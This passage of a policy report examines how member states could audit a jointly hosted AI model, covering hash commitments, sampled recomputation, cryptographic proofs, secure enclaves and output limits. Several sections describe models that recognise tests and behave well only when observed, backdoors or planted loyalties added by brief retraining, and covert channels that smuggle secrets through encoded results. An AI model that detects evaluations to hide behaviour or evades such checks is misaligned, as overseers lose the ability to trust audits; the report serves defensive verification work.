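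A clean test result tells a member much less if the model can recognise when it is being tested. Suppose a member thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden behaviour, and has a test that would catch it 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the member's estimate should fall to about 2%. Now suppose the model recognises the test three quarters of the time and behaves well whenever it does. The test then catches the behaviour only 20% of the time, and a clean result should reduce the estimate only to about 8%.

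*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) draws a similar conclusion, that a lack of observed failures is no longer strong evidence once a model can recognise tests. It recommends that auditors also look inside the model, by training probes to see if the activations that guide its decisions reveal whether it is in a test. A positive result would show that the model has the information it would need to behave differently, though not that it uses it. The result would still help members decide how much weight to put on their other tests, and they could not get it from queries alone.

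### What deeper access can cost the host

The host has to weigh these benefits against the risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues propose a compromise called "de facto" white-box access, in which auditors can run any analysis through an interface but cannot copy the weights. One way to do this is to run such tools inside a secure enclave. They judge that sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to do much harm, but the interface needs careful design because some combinations of weights and activations could let an auditor reconstruct the remaining weights.

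The most detailed assessment of the risks comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research body. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates seven security risks for each kind of access, drawing on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Theft means obtaining a working copy of the model, including by distillation. Reconstruction means learning enough about the developer's methods to build something similar. Manipulation means altering the model itself, while a safeguard bypass gets around the model's protections without changing it. The other three risks are accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended.

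Hurel and colleagues list six types of access in their summary, but their matrix has eight rows because it separates reading the internals from changing them, and training data from test data. A high rating means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder without it. Medium means it makes the harm noticeably easier, and low means it contributes only indirectly. A dash means the matrix lists no risk for that combination. The table omits the matrix's column for weaponisation, which they treat as a possible outcome of the other risks.

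| Access to | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safeguard bypass | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Lingering access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and replies | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, reading only | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
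| Settings and instructions | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connected systems | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect others to revise them. They conclude that every type of access carries some risk, and that permission to change the model's internals is the most dangerous. This permission includes fine-tuning, which is one of the best ways to find suppressed abilities. The host could reduce the danger by letting members fine-tune only a temporary copy on the host's premises and deleting it afterwards, so their changes would not reach the model in use.

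The matrix rates training data high for both reconstruction and accidental exposure, so the records that might best reveal a planted loyalty are among those a host has most reason to withhold. Members could ask to run a screening tool over the data without seeing it themselves. This would protect the host's methods, but members would find only what their tool could recognise.

Sharing a model's weights with outsiders can lead to a leak. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protections, with no sign that Meta intended it.

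The matrix covers closed models and evaluators who work independently or for private companies. It expressly excludes government regulators and law enforcement, so it does not directly cover the members' auditors. Hurel and colleagues' remedies rely partly on contracts, such as confidentiality terms and requirements to destroy data. A host can sue an evaluation company that breaks its contract, but it has little recourse against an allied state whose inspectors do the same. Hurel and colleagues also name state-sponsored groups among the likeliest thieves of a model, and a member's inspectors work for a state. The host might therefore rate several of these risks higher for a member's inspectors than for a private evaluator.

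Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be more likely than auditors to carry know-how to a competitor, since companies regularly try to recruit researchers from one another. A project that employs people from nine countries will have accepted much of that risk before any auditor arrives.

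## Proving that the audited model is the model in use

An audit's results apply only to the version tested, and the version in use can differ from it without anyone being dishonest. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's serving software that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug kept the software from choosing the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), so some English questions got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. An auditor who had examined only the weights would have missed it. The open model Kimi K2 also behaved differently depending on which company sold access to it. On a rough measure of how the model used tools, some companies' versions scored only 61–72% for similarity to a reference version.

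### What has to stay the same

A model's answers depend on its weights, but also on the inference code (the program that runs the model), the number format used for the weights, the rule for picking each token, and the model's instructions, filters and tools. A host short of processors might compress the weights from 16 bits each to 4 to save memory, which would slightly change the answers.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint on checking commercial AI services, proposes a single published fingerprint that would cover the weights exactly as deployed, the number formats, the hidden instructions, and the rules for picking tokens and ending a reply. It would not cover what an outside tool, such as a search engine, returns. A separate model that screens answers would need its own fingerprint, and members should ask for one because they may have judged the shared model safe only with its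 filters on.

After any update, however small, the audit's findings may no longer hold. A model can learn a simple backdoor from few examples, so a brief round of extra training could add the behaviour that auditors had looked for.

### Commitments and hash trees

A commitment relies on a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string, typically 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that gives the same string, or to recover the file from the string.

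The host hashes the weights before the audit and sends the hash to every member. A machine that the members trust then hashes the file the auditors are testing and compares the two hashes. Months later, it can check the file in use the same way. The members hold only 32 bytes, which would be useless to a thief. Somebody might guess the text of a short file, such as the hidden instructions, and confirm the guess by hashing it, so the host adds a long random number to such files before hashing them and reveals the number only to the checking machine.

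If the trusted machine is too small to hold the whole model, it can use a hash tree to check one part. The host cuts a one-terabyte file into about a million pieces and hashes each piece. It then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this for 20 rounds until one hash, the root, is left, which it publishes. To show later that a piece belongs to the file, the host supplies the piece and the 20 neighbouring hashes along its path to the root, which total 640 bytes. The trusted machine recomputes the path and checks that it ends at the published root.

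A commitment fixes which weights file the host has declared, but it does not prove that the processors answering requests are using that file. The British centre that reviewed Huawei's network equipment had a similar problem matching the source code it read to the products Huawei shipped.

### Repeating a sample of the host's work

Members can check that the host is using the audited model by having a trusted machine rerun some of the requests the host has answered. The host logs each request with its settings and reply, and publishes the root of a hash tree over the log, perhaps once a day. The members then pick entries using random numbers they generate themselves. They pick only after the root is published, because otherwise the host could use the audited model for just those entries. The machine loads the committed weights, reruns the chosen requests and compares the answers. It has to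 be on the host's premises because it needs the weights. It should report only whether each entry passed, since the log contains every member's confidential questions.

The comparison is difficult because the same model does not always give the same answer to the same question. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals, and the order depends on how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large open model answered the same question 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely next token, and produced 80 different replies. An honest host would therefore often fail a test that required identical answers.

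One method uses the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices of token. When the provider and the checker use the same seed, more than 98% of tokens match, and where they differ there are usually only two or three alternatives. The checker scores how far each token departs from the one it would have picked, then averages the scores. This detected compression to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens, while subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000. On one model with 30 billion weights, normal variation between types of processor hid the smallest changes until the checker used the same hardware and software as the provider. The tests included compression, wrong settings and a simulated bug, but not a slightly retrained model, which the members would fear most.

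The checker can also compare activations, which exposes 4-bit compression after two tokens. But matching activations show only that the audited model processed the text. A host could generate a reply with another model, run the audited model over it and submit the resulting activations.

Another approach is to remove the variation. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that makes each run repeat bit for bit, so a recheck only has to test whether the outputs are identical. *LLM-42* (2026) lets the model write at normal speed, verifies the result and rolls back whenever it finds a mismatch. Karvonen and colleagues point out that exact repetition depends on keeping the model, software and processors the same, which is difficult across competing companies. A joint project that owns its data centres could require all three to be the same.

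*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that never loads the whole model into the secure enclave. A model calculates in layers, each working on the output of the one before. While the model runs on ordinary processors, the provider saves the numbers that pass between groups of layers and sends the client their hashes. The client later picks a group at random. The enclave checks that group's weights and saved numbers against the hashes, recomputes the group and compares the results. On two language models with 8 and 14 billion weights, AFTUNE made replies 4–15% slower and stored 1 to 4 MB per request, and each check took 6 to 27 seconds.

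AFTUNE has to tolerate small numerical differences, and an attacker could hide changes within that tolerance. In 16-bit arithmetic, the rounding error was often about as large as the smallest alterations that changed an answer. In 32-bit arithmetic it was 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller and the alterations stood out, so Jin and colleagues recommend 32 bits as the minimum. Running a large model in 32 bits would take much more memory than the 16 bits or fewer that operators usually use.

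### What 300 rechecks can show

If the host answers 1% of requests with a different model, a single random recheck misses this with probability 0.99, and 300 rechecks all miss it with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The members therefore catch the host about 95% of the time, however many requests the log contains, provided the log is complete. If the host cheats on only 0.1% of requests, 300 rechecks catch it about 26% of the time, and the members need about 3,000 to reach 95%.

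This assumes that a recheck always recognises the other model and never raises a false alarm. Karvonen and colleagues measured detection at a threshold where an honest provider fails 1% of the time. At that rate, 300 rechecks of an honest host would have about a 95% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Before accusing anyone, the members would need a stricter threshold or a second test that combines evidence from many replies.

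Random samples are also unlikely to catch a host that cheats rarely but at a well-chosen moment. Suppose it alters ten answers to one member's trade negotiators in a log of a million requests. Rechecking 300 random requests has about a 0.3% chance of including any of the ten. If the member draws its 300 from its own 2,000 requests instead, the chance rises to about 80%. Each member should therefore be free to choose which requests to recheck. Jin and colleagues likewise advise clients to concentrate their checks where a suspected attack would have to leave traces.

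### Comparing replies from outside

A member can make a rougher check from its own capital city. It keeps the replies it collected during the audit, asks the live service the same questions, and uses a statistical test to judge whether both sets of replies could have come from the same model. Some of the tests that Karvonen and colleagues review need only the text of the replies.

Such tests are easier to fool than a recheck with a shared seed. In one experiment, Karvonen and colleagues compressed a model and adjusted how randomly it picked tokens until its average score matched the original's. A standard statistical test could then barely distinguish the two models, but the test with a shared seed still could.

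The host must also be unable to recognise the member's questions. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its reference model and keeps about 1 KB of records per token. Auditors send random questions and behave like ordinary users. The members' auditors could pass as ordinary users only if the host has not given them a separate channel.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets a member check an answer without having the weights or trusting the host's machines. The host records every intermediate number in the calculation and commits to the whole record. A formula then derives random challenges from that commitment. The host has only a negligible chance of answering these challenges correctly unless each step in the record follows from the previous one.

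Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, compares such systems. Each ran on a single processor, but the processor types differed, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| System | Weights in the model | Text covered | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32.5 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve (2026, Anthropic) | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.2 billion | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 223 seconds | Yes |

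Producing a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the answer, so proving every answer is impractical. Proving 300 sampled answers of 4,096 tokens would take one processor less than eight hours. But about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights, and Solberg recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token. An optional setting checks every token of an answer, but against a looser standard.

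Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, because a proof needs exact arithmetic. This version behaves differently from the original, so the host would have to serve it and the members would have to audit it. In Solberg's tests on a model with 32 billion weights, the whole-number version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions.

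Song's system keeps the ordinary arithmetic and proves only random samples of the calculation. By default, it accepts a reply even if the host skipped just under half of the computation or replaced just under half of the tokens. Lowering that limit to 10% makes proofs take about 6.6 times as much work. Song chose the limit with money-saving substitutions in mind, such as routing requests to a cheaper model. A host that wanted to tilt the model's advice might need to change only a few words, and Song lists such small tampering as outside the system's aims. The system is also at an early stage, and a proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds.

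Schemes that commit to the intermediate numbers and reveal only a sample of them need much less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a commitment in 5.8 milliseconds, where zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove an answer from the same model. Each proof includes some of the weights, though, so the host would want to limit the number of proofs it gives out. *TensorCommitments* (2026) added less than 1% to the running time of a model with 13 billion weights and caught 96% of the deviations in its tests, compared with 83% for an earlier method.

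### Attested serving

The host could instead run the model inside enclaves, where the chip signs a statement of which software and weights it has loaded. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes this for public agencies that use AI to help score grant applications but want to keep the model secret. For each application, the enclave would sign a record linking the original document, the text the model read, the model and scoring rules, the time and the result. An auditor could then detect a swapped model or an application altered before the model read it. Bicakci stresses that the record is evidence of which model processed which input, and does not show that the decision was good. Members would rely on the audit itself for that.

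### After an update

Any further training by the host changes the fingerprint completely, whether the update is trivial or serious. The members therefore know that they must audit the model again, but not how thoroughly. If the host updates the model every month and a full audit takes the EU code's 20 working days, each audit will end at about the time the next version arrives.

AFTUNE could reduce the work of auditing the new model, because Jin and colleagues also designed it to check extra training. The provider publishes a hash of the starting model, the client hashes the training data, and the provider commits to the model's state at intervals. An enclave then recomputes randomly chosen steps to check that each state follows from the one before. The members would then know that the new model is the audited one trained further on a particular set of data, and could focus their tests on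 what that data might have changed. The process slowed the training of the two language models by 11–36%. Jin and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the training examples were poisoned, checking 10% of the points where data enters the model would catch the attack 97.8% of the time in one configuration.

In AFTUNE the client supplies the data, but in a joint project the host would. The members would have to screen the data before anyone hashed it, because AFTUNE only proves that the host used the declared file. It also does not prove the history of the starting model. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang observe that existing AI rules based on training compute rely on developers' own reports, because no technical means of verifying training exists.

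Cryptographic proofs also need a special commitment to each new version, which takes longer to make than an ordinary hash. According to Solberg, Anthropic's commitment took 39 minutes for its 400.7 billion weights. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which proves training on models of up to 13 billion weights, the commitment took 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights. At that rate, a trillion weights would take about a day and a half.

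### Requests missing from the log

The weakness of these checks is that they depend on a complete log. A host could answer the members' requests with the audited model, record every one, and leave out the requests its intelligence service sends to another version. All 300 rechecks would pass, and running more would not reveal the missing requests. Cryptographic proofs and attested records have the same limit, because each covers one answer and provides no information about answers produced without a proof or record.

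Members could at least protect their own requests if the host signed a receipt for each one and they looked up their receipts in the published hash tree. If an entry were missing, the signed receipt would be evidence against the host. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) addresses a related trick, in which a provider answers an auditor's questions with the declared model while serving users another. Its method requires the provider to commit to a record of the model's internal features before the auditor's query, which adds at most 2.1% overhead when the server handles 32 requests together. Neither method helps with requests from the host's own ministries, which would have no reason to report a missing receipt.

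To find those requests, members need to compare how much computing the data centre did, measured by a source the host cannot adjust, with how much the logged work should have needed. A gap could have an innocent cause, such as failed jobs or a badly calibrated estimate, but members would know where to ask questions. Small gaps would be hard to interpret. If the measurement were accurate to 5%, 500 processors in a data centre of 10,000 could run undeclared work without producing a clear gap, and that is probably enough to give one ministry a private version of the model.

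## Secure enclaves on the project's premises

Hashing the weights and rerunning a sample of the host's work both require a machine beside the model that the host and the members trust equally. A secure enclave is the leading candidate. It could also run the members' own tests without showing the questions to the host or the weights to the members. No joint project has tried this. The evidence comes from a few trials on companies' models and open models, and only one of those trials kept both the model and the questions secret.

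### How an enclave shows what it is running

Someone who rents an ordinary server has to trust its operator, who can read everything in the machine's memory and can run a different program from the one requested and send back false results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains how an enclave removes most of the need for this trust. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor at the factory. The processor derives a private key from them and signs messages with it. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

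The chip also creates a separate encryption key each time an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. It uses this key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk. A technician who removed the memory modules or the disk would find only encrypted data.

Members also need to know what the enclave does with their data. The enclave hashes the software it is running and signs the hash with the chip's private key. This signed report is called an attestation. A valid attestation doesn't protect the data if the software itself is unsafe. For example, if the operating system allows remote logins, the host's administrator could log in after the attestation is signed and change the code. Enclave designers therefore use an operating system that doesn't support a keyboard, screen or remote login, and remove or restrict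 any function that sends messages out.

The enclave's report must cover every layer of software, because a flaw in any of them could expose the data. Each layer hashes the next one before handing control to it, from the firmware through the operating system to the audit program, and the report lists all the hashes. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes gaps in this chain in enclaves that Meta built to run AI on encrypted WhatsApp messages. The auditors found several flaws that broke the system's privacy, which Meta has since fixed. They concluded that any input the hashes leave out, and any missing check, can become a weakness.

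A member can use a hash to check that the software hasn't changed, but not to learn what it does. For that, members need the source code and a build process that always produces the same file from the same source. Japan could then build the published code in Tokyo, hash the result and compare it with the hash in the report. A member without the engineers to do this could rely on another member's result. A substitution would be exposed if even one honest party rebuilt the code and got a different hash.

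Each side then checks the report independently before sending any data. It confirms that the signature traces back to the manufacturer's certificate and compares every hash with the expected value. It also sends the enclave a random number to include in the report, which proves that the report is not a copy of an old one. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. Each side encrypts its data with that key, so the host cannot show a valid report from one machine and collect the data on another.

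Only the manufacturer can rebuild the lowest layer, the code built into the processor. Members have to trust Intel or AMD for it, as they already do for the certificate. Trask and colleagues note that this code is identical for every customer, so an operator cannot use it to target one of them, and conclude that the protection holds unless the operator and the manufacturer collude. Members would still have to decide whether to trust chips that the host keeps in its own building.

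### What each side has to hide

A cloud customer has secrets to protect from the operator, but in an audit both sides have secrets, and each needs to learn something the other wants to hide. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call this a mutual privacy problem in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. By their definition, a privacy problem exists if what one side wants to keep private overlaps with what the other needs to learn. The problem is mutual if this is true for both the model's owner and the evaluator.

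The host of a joint project would want to hide the weights, the architecture, the training methods and data, and the details of its safeguards. Members would want much of this information to interpret their audit results. They would also want a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests.

Members in turn need to hide their questions and scoring method from the host. A question about how to make a pathogen may itself be sensitive, and the host could train the model on any question it has seen. Test questions also end up in training data by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training of about half of 31 models. The host needs only to know that the auditors are staying within the agreed limits, but the easiest way to check this is to watch them work, which would reveal the questions.

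Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen's diesel cars. The cars' software detected an official emissions test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and then changed how the emission controls worked. The software could do this because Volkswagen knew the test procedure in detail. An AI developer would not need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and it controls the system throughout.

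Some companies promise certain customers not to keep their queries, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify such a promise. Test makers have adapted by holding back their best questions. OpenAI's o3 model, for instance, was evaluated on a "semi-private" version of the ARC-AGI reasoning test because the test's creators did not want to expose the fully private version to a company's interface.

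Bucknall and colleagues consider the objection that the public should be able to scrutinise the evaluators' work, which secret tests prevent. They accept much of this, and suggest that an official body could accredit evaluators without publishing their questions. In a joint project, the members' safety institutes could review one another's tests without involving the host.

The other objection is that a model's owner can help evaluators if it knows what they are trying to do. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have made the audit more successful if they had known more about the auditors' approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the owner could give evaluators more access and information instead. Evaluators might then spend time rediscovering what the owner already knows, but they would stay independent.

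Members could develop some tests openly with the host and keep others of similar difficulty secret. If the model did much better on the open tests, members would have reason to suspect that the host had trained it to pass them.

### One audit, step by step

Suppose Japan's safety institute has 10,000 classified questions about pathogens. Trask and colleagues describe a seven-step procedure that uses PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined. Adapted to a joint project, it would go as follows:

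1. The host prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. Japan prepares its questions and the code that scores the answers.
2. The host starts an enclave on the project's machines. Either side could do this in principle, but the weights have to stay on the premises. Whoever starts the enclave can also switch it off, but has no other special power over it.
3. Japan and the host each request a signed report and check it.
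4. The host supplies a dummy model that accepts the same commands as the real one, so that Japan can debug its code. Japan can supply dummy questions for the same purpose.
5. Each side sends its secret files into the enclave over an encrypted connection. The enclave hashes the weights, and Japan compares the result with the commitment the host published earlier.
6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it. The enclave runs nothing without both approvals.
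7. The enclave runs the test, sends the agreed results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

The code review is the difficult part. The host's code may reveal how its model is built, and Japan's scoring code may reveal what Japan is looking for, so each side will want to hide some lines from the other. But Japan cannot safely approve code it cannot read, since the hidden lines might copy its questions and send them out.

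Trask and colleagues' solution works because even a secret program consists of public, elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that cannot send data anywhere. Each side blacks out the lines it wants to hide. The software then checks that these lines use only operations from an approved list and gives the other side a signed confirmation. Japan learns that the hidden lines cannot send its questions out, although it does not know what they calculate.

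This protects Japan's questions, but the host could still tamper with the answers. Hidden lines of code that do only harmless arithmetic could make the model more cautious whenever a question mentions a pathogen. Japan could guard against this by requiring the host to use the same code, confirmed by a matching hash, in everyday service. The host would then have to degrade the model for all its users in order to cheat in the test.

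### What the trials have shown

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial between two organisations, in which OpenMined worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK's safety institute in 2024. Neither side used real secrets. GPT-2, a small public model that OpenAI released in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics processor (GPU) with enclave features.

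With everyone on one call, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, computing the answers and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the other 96% agreeing on what to run, even though the test was tiny and the model was public. Participants also found the technical detail overwhelming and asked for something as simple as the padlock icon that browsers show for a secure website.

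The evaluators could see the model's full architecture, which a real owner would want to hide. Bucknall and colleagues also raise this point, and add that the trial covered only benchmarking, which scores a model on a fixed set of questions. The non-profit OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial did not reach its main goal of having two organisations protect real secrets from each other.

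Google DeepMind says it has now reached that goal. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced on 27 August 2026 that outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of the company's smaller closed models, in an enclave on Google's cloud. The first evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, which used questions from MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks. The questions covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and no model had processed them before.

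Singapore's safety institute then ran its own questions, which were meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. This is the closest precedent for a member's audit, because a government body tested a foreign company's model on that company's machines without revealing its questions or receiving the weights.

The trial had limits that would matter more between states than between partners. Trask and colleagues report that running the model with only open-source components would have taken too much engineering work, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The operating system's source code was open, but outsiders could not rebuild the system exactly because the build process requires private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

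Google therefore owned the model, ran the machines and vouched for the enclave. The evaluators still gained some protection, since a Google employee could not simply read their questions in the machine's memory. But the design assumes that the machines' operator does not collude with the chip's manufacturer, and here the operator was also the party the questions had to be hidden from. The host of a joint project would be in the same position. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, says that providers of enclave services need to let users verify every layer of trusted software, and that the technology cannot secure a whole system by itself. Members could reasonably demand both open code and their own verification service before sending classified questions.

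The trial shows that the procedure works and that a company's lawyers and engineers will agree to it. Because the paper gives no scores, the trial does not show whether secret questions reveal faults that open ones miss. The evaluators could only query the model, and the test ran on a single H100 with 80 GB of memory. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would need at least 13 H100s. Trask and colleagues list enclaves that span many machines as their next step.

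In another 2026 trial, the Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, in an enclave across eight H200 GPUs. The model was much larger than in the previous trial, with about 744 billion weights, but it was not secret. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the trial used a tool from the UK institute to copy out the model's activations as it ran. The design also lets auditors alter activations and calculate gradients, and it restricts and monitors what they export. Tlaie, of Pour Demain, had already argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) for audits that go beyond querying.

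The enclave reportedly made auditing 33–38% slower, compared with 5–7% for ordinary use of a model. The slowdown comes mostly from encrypting the traffic between the main processor and the GPU. Normally the software records the hundreds of instructions needed to produce one token, and the GPU replays them after a single command. The auditing tool cannot copy anything out during a replay, so it has to turn the recording off. The main processor then sends every instruction separately over the encrypted link.

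An auditor would notice a larger slowdown than these percentages. In one set of timings from the same trial, the model took 0.445 seconds for a piece of work normally, 1.567 seconds with the auditing tool, and 2.168 seconds with the tool inside an enclave. Inspecting the model in an enclave therefore took almost five times as long as ordinary use, and most of the delay came from the tool. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that future versions could avoid some of it by turning off the recording only for the layers under inspection.

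The account of the trial comes from Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service that Pour Demain used, so members would want an independent repeat. The trial also had no secret weights to protect, since GLM-5.1 has a permissive open-source licence and a public repository, according to SemiAnalysis. The trial shows that internal tests of a model this large can run in an enclave at a bearable cost, but not that a model's owner would allow them on a secret model, or that the export controls would stop an evaluator who was trying to steal one.

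### Tying a result to a model

A member that receives a good result from an enclave needs proof of which model produced it, and other members may want to check that proof. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for this, designed at the University of Cambridge. The model's owner sends its encrypted weights to the enclave, and the auditor sends its encrypted questions and code. The enclave runs the test in a sealed-off area so neither side's code can interfere with the rest of the system. It then publishes a single overall result in a public log, with a signed statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, the questions and the code.

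The protocol also covers everyday use. When a user sends a question, an enclave loads the model and stops if the model's hash doesn't match the one in the log. The answer comes with a signed statement that links the question, the answer, the model and its audit result. If a member's ministry later received a dangerous answer, it could use this statement to show that the audit had missed something.

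The prototype ran on Amazon's enclaves, which have no GPU, so Schnabl and colleagues had to use a model with only 8 billion weights and compress it to 4 bits per weight. On 500 questions from a general knowledge test, the compressed model answered 51.4% correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, while a GPU produced 202.

They put the enclave's cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but their price table implies about 48 times, since 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU. The lower figure matches their test on ordinary processors without an enclave. They estimate that GPU enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times. The trial with GLM-5.1 suggests the overhead could now be much lower, at least for ordinary queries.

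Compression also makes the audited model slightly different from the original. In an optional first step, an enclave does the compression and signs a statement that the compressed model came from the original. Members would still have to judge whether the two models behave similarly enough. A joint project could avoid this question by auditing the model in the exact form the project uses.

The protocol relies on trust in the enclave's manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' enclaves, so that each party can choose which signature to believe. But breaking any one of those enclaves is enough to leak the weights or the questions. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking each of three types of enclave, independently. The chance that all three are broken, leaving no reliable signature, is about 0.01%, but the chance that at least one is broken,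 exposing the secrets, is about 14%. With a single enclave, both chances would be 5%.

The host and the members would disagree about how many enclaves to use. Members care most about getting a true result, which favours several, while the host cares most about protecting the weights, which favours one. One compromise would be to run the secret questions in one enclave and repeat only a small set of unclassified questions on the others, using a less capable model whose loss the project could accept. Any disagreement between the enclaves would be a sign that one was faulty, although this would not directly expose a false signature from the first enclave.

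### What may leave the enclave

An enclave protects the weights only if the results leaving it do not contain them. The host would therefore limit how much information may leave and in what form.

Suppose the model has a trillion one-byte weights, or 1 TB. Japan asks its 10,000 questions and the model answers each with 100 tokens, a million tokens in all. If Japan receives one bit for each question, pass or fail, the results come to about 1 kilobyte, or a few kilobytes with labels. Japan might instead want the activations. A model with 50 layers that each produce 10,000 two-byte numbers has about 1 MB of activations per token, so a million tokens would produce 1 TB, as much as the weights.

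| What leaves the enclave | Size for a million tokens | Audits needed to export 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail for each question | About 1 KB | About 800 million |
| One two-byte score per token | 2 MB | 500,000 |
| Text of the replies | About 4 MB | 250,000 |
| Raw activations | 1 TB | 1 |

An auditor who took away 1 TB of activations would not have a working copy of the model, but the host could not easily tell how much of the weights a skilled auditor might reconstruct from them. The usual solution is to run the analysis inside the enclave. Japan would send in a probe, such as one it has trained to detect deception, and take away only the probe's score for each token. This reduces the output by a factor of 500,000 and still lets Japan use the activations.

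A size limit does not stop every leak, because many of the host's secrets are short. The number of layers in the model, for example, fits in one byte. If Japan's scoring code could read the model's internals, it could mark the first eight questions as passed or failed in a pattern that encodes that number. The host could prevent this by letting the code see only the model's replies, or by requiring a public scoring program for any test that reads the internals. Rounding the overall score to the nearest percentage point would also leave little room for a hidden message.

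Replies carry a different risk, distillation, in which someone uses them to train another model to imitate the shared one. If eight members each ran one such audit a month, they would take away about 384 MB of text a year, or nearly 100 million tokens. That is tiny compared with the size of the weights, but useful as training data. The host would want to track the total across all members, particularly if they might pool their replies.

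The members need output limits of their own, because the host's would not protect their questions. Japan's 10,000 questions, at about 400 bytes each, come to 4 MB. A cap of 10 MB per audit would keep the weights safe but still let the host's code secretly send out every question. The enclave should therefore send the host nothing that depends on the questions, and it should release the results in a form that only Japan can read.

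The host then cannot read what Japan is taking out, but it can inspect and approve the program that prepares the output, and the enclave's report proves that this program is the one running. The host would know, for example, that the program releases only 10,000 bits, without knowing what they are. Larger systems may leak information in ways that no such program controls. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that when many GPUs work together, the timing of the messages between them could reveal details of the model.

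Tight limits also make the audit less informative. A pass mark suits a question with a known answer, but an auditor looking for a hidden loyalty has to read replies and follow up on anything odd, which is impossible if the host allows only overall scores. In the 2026 trial, AVERI received the encrypted replies and its staff judged them.

Members might get round this by placing an AI agent of their own in the enclave. It could read all the replies and activations, follow up its own leads and send out a short report, so members could set a low limit on its output without restricting what it reads. Such agents still miss many planted behaviours, and one working inside the enclave could not easily ask a human colleague for help.

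### What enclaves settle, and what they leave open

Enclaves help most with checking the model's safety. They let a member ask the model classified questions without revealing them to the host, which testing through the host's interface can't guarantee. The agreement still has to specify a helpful-only version of the model, one that doesn't refuse requests. The enclave's report can then prove that the host supplied the version it declared.

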